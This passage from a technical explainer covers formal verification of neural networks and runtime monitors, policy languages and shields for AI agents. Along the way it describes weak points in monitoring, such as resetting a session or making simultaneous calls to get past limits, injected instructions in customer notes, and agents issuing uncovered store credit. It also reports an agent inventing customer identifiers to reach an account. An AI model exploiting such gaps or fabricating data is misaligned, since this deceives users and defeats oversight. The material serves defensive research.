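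CROWN, a better method, bounds each part by straight lines in *x*, which preserves the parts' dependence on the same input. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(2*x* − 1) is at most *x*, and ReLU(*x*) equals *x*. Therefore *y* is at most *x* − *x* = 0, which is the true maximum, so no split is needed.

For the lower bound, we can use the line *s*(2*x* − 1) with any slope *s* between 0 and 1, since ReLU(2*x* − 1) is never below it. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1 for *y*, while a slope of 0.5 gives −0.5, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN automatically searches for good slopes, one for each uncertain neuron.

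These methods are sound, meaning that they never prove a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one. If a proof attempt fails, a tool can split the problem further, for example by treating positive and negative inputs to one ReLU separately. With enough splits and time, it will prove or disprove the property. In the worst case, each ReLU doubles the number of cases, so the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network would give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases. Good bounds rule out most cases early, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

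Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested a network whose one hidden layer has 262,144 neurons. Its weights take about 4 gigabytes, but computing the bounds took nearly 27. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each needed, but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. A second technique reduced peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds. When the tool also split the problem into cases, the adjustable slopes used most of the memory, and neither technique divides them between processors.

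### Certificates for systems that involve chance

The properties so far concern one pass through a network. A robot or an agent acts many times, and chance influences what happens in between. A certificate can bound the risk over the whole run without following every possible run. It assigns a number to each state, under three conditions:

- No number is negative.
- Every unsafe state has a number of at least 1.
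- From every state, the average number after the next step is no higher than the current one.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the number assigned to the starting state. The following numbers work for the refund chain with single probabilities.

| State | Number | Average after one step |
|---|---|---|
| *request* | 0.011 | 0.95 × 0.00022 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.011 = 0.010649 |
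| *verified* | 0.00022 | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.011 = 0.00022 |
| *paid correctly* | 0 | 0 |
| *paid wrongly* | 1 | 1 |

The average never exceeds the state's own number in any row, so the risk of a wrongful payment is at most 1.1%. Solving the equations earlier gave the exact figure of 1.06%.

If a million cases start in *request*, their numbers add up to 11,000, and on average this total can't rise. Every case that ends in *paid wrongly* contributes 1 to the total and no case contributes less than 0, so on average at most 11,000 cases can end there. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and the assignment of numbers is a supermartingale certificate.

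Certificates also work when the probabilities are given as intervals, provided the third condition holds for the worst allowed distribution. If the certificate assigns 0.0163 to *request* and 0.000326 to *verified*, the worst-case average from *request* is about 0.0162, so the risk is at most 1.63% for every chain within the intervals.

A certificate saves little effort on four states, but it can be a formula, which a solver can check over infinitely many states at once. Engineers have long used similar functions for systems without chance. A Lyapunov function, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, keeps falling until the system comes to rest, which proves that the system is stable. A barrier certificate is below a threshold on the starting states and above it on the unsafe ones, and no step can cross the threshold.

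The refund certificate shows that a wrongful payment is unlikely, but it doesn't show that honest customers get their money. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate that guarantees, with at least a stated probability, that a system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state.

### Training a network to be the proof

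Somebody still has to find the numbers, and guessing is risky because a certificate that is slightly too optimistic fails. If the retailer tried 0.0105 for *request* and 0.00021 for *verified*, the average after one step from *request* would be about 0.01062, which is higher than 0.0105.

For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to compute the certificate. They sample steps of the system and adjust the network until the conditions hold on all of them. A separate solver then searches the whole model for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, researchers add that state to the training data and repeat the loop. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid. This proof relies on the solver and the model of the system being correct, but not on the training, since a badly trained network fails the check. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex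 Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a research programme built on this loop, which can also produce a controller along with its proof.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to chip designs with specifications in linear temporal logic. Suppose the specification is that every request eventually gets a reply. A tool translates the negation of this specification into an automaton with a marked state that means "still waiting". A run violates the specification only if the automaton can stay in that state for ever. The network assigns a number to each combination of chip state and automaton state. This number must fall at every step that begins in the marked state and never rise at any other step. Because the chip has finitely many states, the number cannot keep falling for ever, so every request must eventually get a reply.

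On 194 standard verification tasks, a prototype completed 11% more tasks than the leading commercial model checker, and 34% and 60% more than two academic ones, averaged over time limits of up to five hours. This is a strong result against mature tools, but the method used a neural network only as part of the proof. The chips it verified contained no neural networks, and their models had no probabilities.

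*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) divides a long task into stages, trains a separate policy and certificate for each, and combines them into a guarantee for the whole task. If each of ten stages succeeds with probability at least 99% from every state in which the previous stage can end, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 90%. Because failure probabilities accumulate across stages, the method is also designed to lower them at each stage and to avoid certifying stages that the overall specification doesn't need. More recent theory extends certificates to a wider range of specifications and models. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers a class of properties that includes all of linear temporal logic, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) covers decision processes whose probabilities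 contain unknown parameters.

The physical systems in this work remain small. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. One certificate benchmark in the 2026 verification competition uses control problems with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds, and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a drone with six state variables and replaces its physics with a small trained network to make the proof easier. The number of variables matters because many checkers divide the state space into cells. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

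### The 2026 verification competition

The competition compares tools that prove or refute properties of a single network. In July 2026, thirteen tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track, usually with a time limit of seconds or minutes per problem. The table shows five of the tools.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
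| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the straight-line bounds described above with splitting, and solved 94% of the problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries the bounds once without splitting, still solved 46%. Vibecheck, which two developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second. AI can evidently now build a competitive verifier quickly, although the verification problems are as hard as before.

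The 94% partly reflects how the organisers chose the problems. Nearly a third of them come from one benchmark with networks of about 4,000 parameters. The tools' teams also voted on which benchmarks belonged in the main track. But some benchmarks leave out problems that simple methods can solve, which makes the figure more impressive.

Wrong answers are a bigger concern for a proof tool than unsolved problems, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer while awarding 10 for a correct one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. To catch wrong answers, one benchmark encodes logic puzzles whose answers are already known, and another contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Ladner and colleagues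 hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

Proofs are also easier for networks trained with verification in mind, but this training tends to reduce accuracy. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. One network classifies 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0% when each pixel may change by up to 2 parts in 255. For changes of up to 8 parts in 255, a network with the same architecture reaches 57.2% accuracy and 35.5% proven robustness. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly.

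### The distance to a frontier language model

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Frontier developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The gap is also wider than parameter counts suggest, because the largest network is an ordinary image classifier, and some of its verification problems change only a single pixel. Language models are transformers, whose attention layers are harder to bound, and the two networks in the competition's transformer benchmark have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

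Attention is difficult to bound because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose *q* and *k* each lie between −1 and 1. Their product never exceeds the flat bound *q* − *k* + 1, but at *q* = 1 and *k* = −1 this bound gives 3 while the product is −1. The bound *k* − *q* + 1 is exact at that point but equally loose at the opposite corner, *q* = −1 and *k* = 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, blend the two bounds using methods developed for ReLU. This gave tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks across ten models, including TinyBERT, a small language model. They still describe the verification of transformers as being at a very early stage.

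Work on larger language models has so far covered only parts of them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Working one layer at a time, they bounded how far each layer could differ from a simpler stand-in network used to interpret it when synonyms replaced words in the input. They did not propagate the inputs through the earlier layers, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified bounds on attention in GPT-2's first two layers. In the second layer, when inputs could vary by 0.001, its method settled 47.9% of one type of query, compared with 0.2% for CROWN.

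A refund agent adds another difficulty because its model produces a reply one token at a time and feeds each token back into its input. Proving a property of a 1,000-token reply therefore means reasoning about 1,000 passes through the network, with random choices between them.

Larger computers and better bounds would help with some properties but not with others.

| Property | Does an exact statement exist? | Main obstacle to a proof |
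|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is approaching from straight ahead | Yes | Little, since the networks are small |
| A controller keeps a drone stable | Yes, given a model of the drone | Size, as the number of state variables grows |
| A vision system recognises every pedestrian | No | Missing specification |
| GPT-2 predicts the same next token after any one-word synonym swap | Yes, given a list of synonyms | Size, and the property is often false |
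| The refund agent's model never produces a payment call unless its input contains a recorded pass | Yes | Size |
| The model never helps a fraudster | No | Missing specification, then size |

The fourth row shows that a property may not be worth proving even if it is stated exactly. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its prediction after 21% of synonym swaps. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

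Researchers have tried to define "the same meaning" exactly. In the competition's language benchmark, a larger model turns each sentence and several paraphrases of it into points, and the smallest box containing those points becomes the set of inputs. The proof shows that a small classifier assigns every point in the box to the same class. Even with faster solvers, a customer's actual paraphrase might fall outside the box, or a sentence with a different meaning might fall inside it.

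Daggitt and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the safety-critical properties can be formally verified while the neural components handle the other goals. For the refund agent in the fifth row, engineers would verify the program that blocks unverified payments and leave the language model unverified, so the retailer doesn't need to wait for bigger proofs.

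## Enforcing rules while an AI agent acts

A language model acts by producing text that describes a tool call, which ordinary software then reads and carries out. Enforcement puts a check between these two steps, such as a program that blocks unverified payments. The proof that no unverified payment can go through is short because it covers only this program, which may be a few dozen lines long, and not the model.

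The guarantee fails if the agent can move the money another way, such as through a command line on a machine that stores the payment password. It also fails if the warehouse record is wrong or the agent can edit it. The guarantee covers only the calls that pass through the program, so the agent can still tell a customer that a blocked refund is on its way.

### Trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for such checks. A rule has a name and three parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a proposed action, a change of state or the end of the task. The check lists yes-or-no conditions, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The last part, "enforce", states what happens then. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. This Bob is the user's son, but the user may know other Bobs:

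```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If so, the transfer goes ahead; otherwise, the agent pauses until the user approves or cancels it. A rule can also end the task (`stop`), run a fixed action (`invoke_action`) or make the language model re-examine its plan (`llm_self_examine`). The last option is the weakest because the next step then depends on the model's output.

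The grammar has no "before" or "since". Each condition is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far, so an engineer can write a rule about earlier events but must program the search through the run by hand.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent. The first, which writes and runs code, received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports "over 90%", which matches these counts if you exclude two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. The rules did badly on side-channel weaknesses, through which a program leaks secrets indirectly, flagging only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs, as a user would, and let 58 run because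 they were harmless.

The second agent controls a simulated household robot. Its rule on pouring lists the things that may get wet, so the robot can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

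The third test used the Apollo self-driving platform in eight scenarios where the car had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or got stuck. Here the rules change the car's settings instead of blocking it. One rule sets the following distance to 10 metres and the yielding distance to 15 if the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away. With the rules, the car complied in every run.

These results show that the language can express useful rules and that checking them takes only milliseconds. They provide little evidence about hazards that nobody listed, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested.

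### A refund that the monitor blocks

Many rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. Barke and Murali describe a runtime monitor that keeps a current record of evidence, permissions and obligations, so it doesn't have to reread the whole log before each call. Suppose the refund agent needs a recorded pass and the customer's confirmation of the exact amount before it can make a payment. Changing the amount cancels the confirmation. After the payment, neither the pass nor the confirmation can be reused, and the agent must send a receipt before it closes the case.

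| Event or proposed action | Facts afterwards | Obligations afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse passes the lamp | Lamp passed | None | Recorded |
| Customer confirms £40 | Lamp passed; £40 confirmed | None | Recorded |
| Agent lowers the refund to £25 | Lamp passed | None | Allowed |
| Agent proposes to pay £25 | Lamp passed | None | Blocked: £25 not confirmed |
| Customer confirms £25 | Lamp passed; £25 confirmed | None | Recorded |
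| Agent proposes to pay £25 | None | Send receipt | Allowed |
| Agent proposes to close the case | None | Send receipt | Blocked: receipt not sent |
| Agent sends the receipt | None | None | Allowed |
| Agent closes the case | None | None | Allowed |

The monitor returns the reason for each block, which shows the agent what is missing. After the first block, the agent only has to ask the customer about the new amount.

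Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions. The monitor can keep the case open, but it can't make the agent send a receipt. To guarantee the receipt, the monitor would have to send it itself. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce nothing beyond safety properties.

The facts must also come from a source that the agent cannot fake. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested its research system, Agent-C, with an extra tool called `action_confirmed`. If the agent itself calls such a tool, the call shows only that the agent reported a confirmation. A button that the customer presses would be better evidence that the customer confirmed the action.

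### What different rule languages can express

#### Access policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now sells this kind of enforcement for commercial agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and tools and checks each request against the customer's policies, which are written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. One AWS sample policy lets a user named "refund-agent" issue refunds of less than $500. The gateway denies any action that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids an action overrides any that permits it.

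Cedar has no loops or stored state, so a solver can analyse a whole set of policies before anyone uses them. In one example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the first policy allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, while the second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second cancels the first completely, and the solver reports the conflict.

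The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, a bulk-discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and an engineer adds a condition to that exception. The change looks stricter but makes the policy looser, because the exception now covers fewer orders. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy refused. Cedar's developers also maintain a formal specification of the language in Lean, along with tools for testing it on random inputs.

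#### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar judges each request by itself, so it can't express "before". In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which adds conditions on an agent's earlier actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) traces these conditions to metric first-order temporal logic, which has time limits and can compare values such as account numbers across events. The refund rule below adapts a policy on share sales from AWS's *Temporal policies*:

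```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Pay", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"CheckReturn"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.item: context.input.item,
    output.passed: true
  }
};
```

The agent may pay for an item only if it looked up that item's return within the past hour and the record showed that the item had passed inspection. The rule refers to the look-up rather than the inspection because a condition can only cover events from the past 24 hours, and the inspection may have taken place several days ago.

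Temporal conditions make Cedar policies more expressive, but InfoQ reports that the solver that finds conflicts between policies can't analyse these conditions. It also reports that support for rules about what must eventually happen is still only planned. AWS allows at most 25 temporal policies per policy engine and three temporal operators per policy.

History covers a single session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. A caller who has reached a limit of three transfers can therefore open a new session and make three more. Opening a new session doesn't get around the refund rule above, because the new session's history contains no look-up.

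Agents can also make several calls at once. InfoQ describes a policy that caps the total of completed transfers at $5,000. If an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, none has completed, so the policy allows all three. Counting requested transfers instead of completed ones blocks the third. A sample policy in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* seems to have the same flaw. It limits each approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval, so two simultaneous transfers could both pass.

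Agent-C's rules can apply to future calls as well as past ones, such as requiring an agent to close every file it opens, and they can depend on data in the order database. Before each call, a solver adds the call to the log and checks whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. It can go back to an earlier point within the call if the model is open-weight, but has to start the call again if the model is closed. The paper proves that an allowed call never makes the rules impossible to satisfy if the run could still satisfy them before that call.

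On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service in which a language model plays the customer, GPT-5 alone followed the rules in 83.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 77.4%. Both reached 100% with Agent-C. Open-weight models averaged 38% alone, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

The 100% measures compliance with the formulas, and at least one formula is looser than the policy it translates. The policy requires that a gift card receiving a refund already belong to the customer, but the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool makes a further check, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant.

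#### Labels on data

Unlike rules about the order of calls, information-flow labels track where the text inside a call came from. Anything derived from labelled data inherits the label, as with the calendar agent's private events. A label can also record that an outsider wrote the text. The monitor blocks any call whose labels conflict with the rules for that tool or recipient. This would stop the hidden instruction in a customer's delivery notes from triggering a goodwill credit.

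A language model's output may depend on anything in its input, so one email from an outsider can make everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted. The monitor would then block nearly every call. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, reduces this problem by using two models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request alone. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the values it extracts keep that text's labels.

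| Design | What its rules can refer to | What it cannot express directly |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The proposed action and any condition that an engineer programs | The order of events |
| Cedar | The current request and who is making it | Anything earlier in the run |
| Dogwood | Earlier calls in the session, with counts, totals and time limits | What must eventually happen |
| Agent-C | Calls before and after this one, and the state of the database | Whether untrusted text influenced a call |
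| Information-flow labels | Where data came from and who may receive it | Order, counts and deadlines |

### Shields and backup controllers

Sometimes an action is harmless now but makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a warehouse robot moves along a row of squares towards a shelf. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one square per step, and then it moves. It has five free squares ahead and a speed of 2. If it accelerates to 3, it has two free squares left after moving, so a check that looks only one step ahead would allow this. But the robot can then slow only to 2, which uses up both squares, and at the following step it hits the shelf at a speed of 1.

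A shield prevents this by working backwards through a model of the robot. It marks every collision state as unsafe, then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more states to mark. While the robot operates, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. In the example, moving at speed 3 and then braking takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares, so the shield blocks the acceleration. Staying at speed 2 and then braking takes 2 + 1 = 3 squares, so the shield allows it.

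Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield can give the learning agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The robot can then learn without hitting anything, provided the model is right. However, a network trained this way may never learn to avoid shelves, in which case the shield has to stay in place after training.

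If the model includes probabilities, the shield can limit risk. For the refund agent, the earlier calculation gave a 1.06% chance of a wrongful payment if it waits for the warehouse and 1.25% if it accepts a photograph. A shield with a limit of 1.2% would stop the agent from accepting the photograph. A limit of 1% would block both actions and leave the agent with no allowed action, so some shields instead compare each action with the safest one available.

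Computing a shield requires a model small enough to search. The simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, needs only a simple backup controller that engineers can verify and a test of whether that controller can still keep the system safe. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. The backup takes over if the complex controller's next action would put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover. For the warehouse robot, the backup could be "brake at every step", and the test would be the sum of squares above. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller was based on the older control laws of the 747.

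A simplex system may be stricter than a shield because it checks only one way to stay safe. If the robot could also turn into a side aisle, a shield might allow a speed at which the robot could not brake in time.

For a language-model agent, the backup is usually to stop and pass the case to a person. That is safe for a refund, because a refund can wait. The dressing robot's emergency stop can hurt somebody, so it would need a backup that can finish or reverse the movement.

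### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action doesn't complete the customer's task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish tasks without breaking rules, with and without a verifier. The study used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked alone, with a planner and a general verifier, or with a planner and a verifier that also had the company's rules. Each model attempted every task three times in each setup, for a total of 2,970 runs.

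The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The table compares models working alone with models whose verifier had the rules.

| Model and domain | Safe success, alone | Safe success, with verifier | Unsafe success, alone | Unsafe success, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
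| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Adding a verifier never lowered the rate of safe success (SSR), which was already close to zero without one. The table therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR". The verifier did clearly increase token use, since the agents with planners and verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

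This verifier was also very different from a formal monitor, because it was the same small model with a different prompt, and the system let the last proposal through after three rejections. Proposals got through this way in only 28 runs, so this doesn't explain the result.

Invented data was a much bigger problem. When a customer was reluctant to share personal details in one retail run without a verifier, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent gained access to an account. An audit found invented identifiers or similar lapses in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. This is hard to reconcile with the 94% interception rate for the same model and domain unless the verifier missed most of the inventions. A verifier that only reads text could easily miss them, because an invented postcode looks like a real one.

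Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. One of AWS's sample policies already does this for transfers, by permitting them only to accounts that an earlier look-up returned. Neither check would catch the invented name "John Doe", because it was an input to the look-up. A program would have to compare the name with what the customer had written.

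Blocking an action closes one route to a goal, but the agent still pursues the goal. To succeed safely, it has to understand why the action was blocked, find a permitted route and finish before it runs out of turns. Sah and colleagues report that success after an intervention ranged from about 21% in simpler tasks to almost zero in complex retail ones. An agent that recovers from one block in five would complete only 4% of tasks with two independent blocks.

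Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication and gave the evidence their lowest certainty rating. They cite two related benchmarks. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule. In the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents on the same tasks.

Stronger models should break fewer rules and respond better when a call is rejected. With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose more for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, from 25.5% to 53.3%, which suggests that the results depend on exact checks and a second attempt at each blocked call as well as on model strength.

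*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) used a frontier model to turn written policies into programs that check an agent's calls and explain each violation. On telecom support tasks, Qwen3-30B's score rose from 32% to 42% with checks based on the policy alone. It reached 71% after the researchers studied some runs and added rules that the policy had left out. For example, the policy allowed a top-up of "at most 2GB" where the task required exactly 2GB. A further check, which listed the tool calls that each request seemed to need, raised the score to 88%. The first gain of ten points is the fairest measure of enforcing the policy, because the later gains came from added rules and from a check that is closer to coaching than to enforcement. With the full set of checks, GPT-5.4 Mini's score rose from 72% to 95%.

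None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at finding actions that no rule covers. If the retailer blocks payments for unverified items but forgets about store credit, a capable agent trying to satisfy a customer can issue credit without breaking any rule. Denying every action that no policy permits closes this gap, but cautious checks can also prevent safe work. When Bhat and colleagues derived checks from a vaguer safety policy, the agent's safety score rose from 49% to 58%, but the checks blocked some tasks that it could have completed safely.

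## Predicting violations before they happen

Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It puts a pot of water on to boil, and the user then sends it to fetch a parcel from the porch. The rule permits the robot to leave and to take every later step of the errand. The violation happens when the ten minutes run out, and there may be no action at that moment for a program to block. A monitor that reacts to the violation can report it, but the pot may already have boiled dry.

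Engineers could estimate how likely the robot is to break the rule if it carries on, and intervene once the risk gets too high. This could allow harmless two-minute errands, which a ban on leaving while the stove is on would rule out. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that takes this approach, estimating the risk with a Markov chain learned from recorded runs of the agent.

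### From recorded runs to a probability

ProbGuard takes its atoms from the specification. The stove rule is written as `AG !( stove_on & !in_kitchen & over_limit )`, which means the stove must never be on while the robot is out of the kitchen and over the time limit. The atoms are therefore *stove_on*, *in_kitchen* and *over_limit*. The last becomes true once the robot has been away for ten minutes.

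The monitor then reduces each concrete state, with all its positions and temperatures, to three true-or-false values, which gives at most eight abstract states. An engineer removes the impossible ones and lists which transitions can occur. Adapting the system to a new domain took 200 to 250 lines of Python.

Next, a program counts transitions in the recorded runs. In the paper's example, the runs contain 184 steps that begin with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen. The robot turns the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or 16.85%.

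A transition that never occurs in the recordings would get a probability of zero, which could hide the only route to a violation. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, a method called Laplace smoothing. If three transitions are possible from that first state, 31/184 becomes 32/187, or 17.11%, and a possible transition that was never recorded gets 1/187, or 0.53%. Smoothing has a much larger effect on states that the robot rarely visits. If a state has two possible successors, one of them a violation, and none of its four recorded visits led to the violation, the smoothed chance of a violation at the next step is still 1/6.

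PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from each abstract state, using the PCTL query `P=? [ G !unsafe ]`. Here is a small chain with invented numbers:

| Current state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Stove on, robot in the kitchen | No change (0.50); stove off for good (0.30); robot away (0.20) |
| Stove on, robot away for less than ten minutes | No change (0.15); robot back in the kitchen (0.75); over the limit (0.10) |

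Solving the equations gives a 92.7% chance of staying safe while the robot is in the kitchen and 81.8% while it is away. The monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves if the threshold is 90%, but does nothing until the violation if it is 80%.

ProbGuard can intervene by stopping the agent or by adding an alert to its prompt. The alert includes the rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely, but it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the violation.

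### Warnings in driving

In the 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers tested the monitor on the Apollo driving platform, which combines neural networks with hand-written control code and contains no language model. They recorded 30 runs for each of seven scenarios that lead to a violation, and measured how many seconds the first alarm preceded the violation. They also counted false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios, such as lane changes and pedestrian crossings.

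| Violation | Warning at threshold 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Red light, first scenario | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Red light, second scenario | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Red light, third scenario | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
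| Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The warning of 38.66 seconds is useless in practice, because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. Only the threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms. At that setting the monitor raises an alarm only when it estimates the chance of a violation at more than 70%, and three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of these came 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

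The 15.84-second warning time may also be less impressive than it seems. It was the same at every threshold, and REDriver, an older tool that uses robustness scores, gave exactly the same warning time at its strictest setting. Both tools may have raised the alarm at the start of the run. If so, they identified a dangerous scenario, which is easier than identifying the moment when a drive becomes dangerous.

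### Warnings in household tasks

The second evaluation used simulated household tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, again with 30 recorded runs per task.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Alert in the prompt, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt, threshold 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, threshold 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, threshold 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
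| Halt, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The alerts cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent left about 90% of tasks unfinished. Alerts were better on both measures than halting at a threshold of 0.5, presumably because an agent that receives an alert can turn off the stove and continue the task.

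Running PRISM for each decision takes about 430 milliseconds. The chain does not change while the robot works, so ProbGuard can compute the probabilities beforehand and look them up. A lookup takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 28 milliseconds for models with 16 abstract states and less than 50 milliseconds for those with 32, which is short compared with a call to a language model. However, each additional atom can double the number of states.

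Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37% figure to support their view that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. The figure comes from a single study of one fairly weak model.

### What the statistical guarantee requires

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the computed probability of staying safe is close to the true one. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household chains need between 530 and 100,000 runs. The driving chains need between 185 and 1,016, but only without smoothing and under a narrower guarantee. Both evaluations used 30 runs, so the guarantee covers neither. The researchers acknowledge this and present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful with little data.

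Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 runs for estimating a single probability this precisely. With 30 runs, it allows an error of about 0.25. Even an error of 0.1 is large for a monitor with a threshold of 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor intervenes at an estimate of 0.86, but with an error of up to 0.1, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96.

The theorem behind the smaller figures is about the chance of failure from the initial state. A monitor needs the chance of failure from the agent's current state, which few recorded runs may have passed through.

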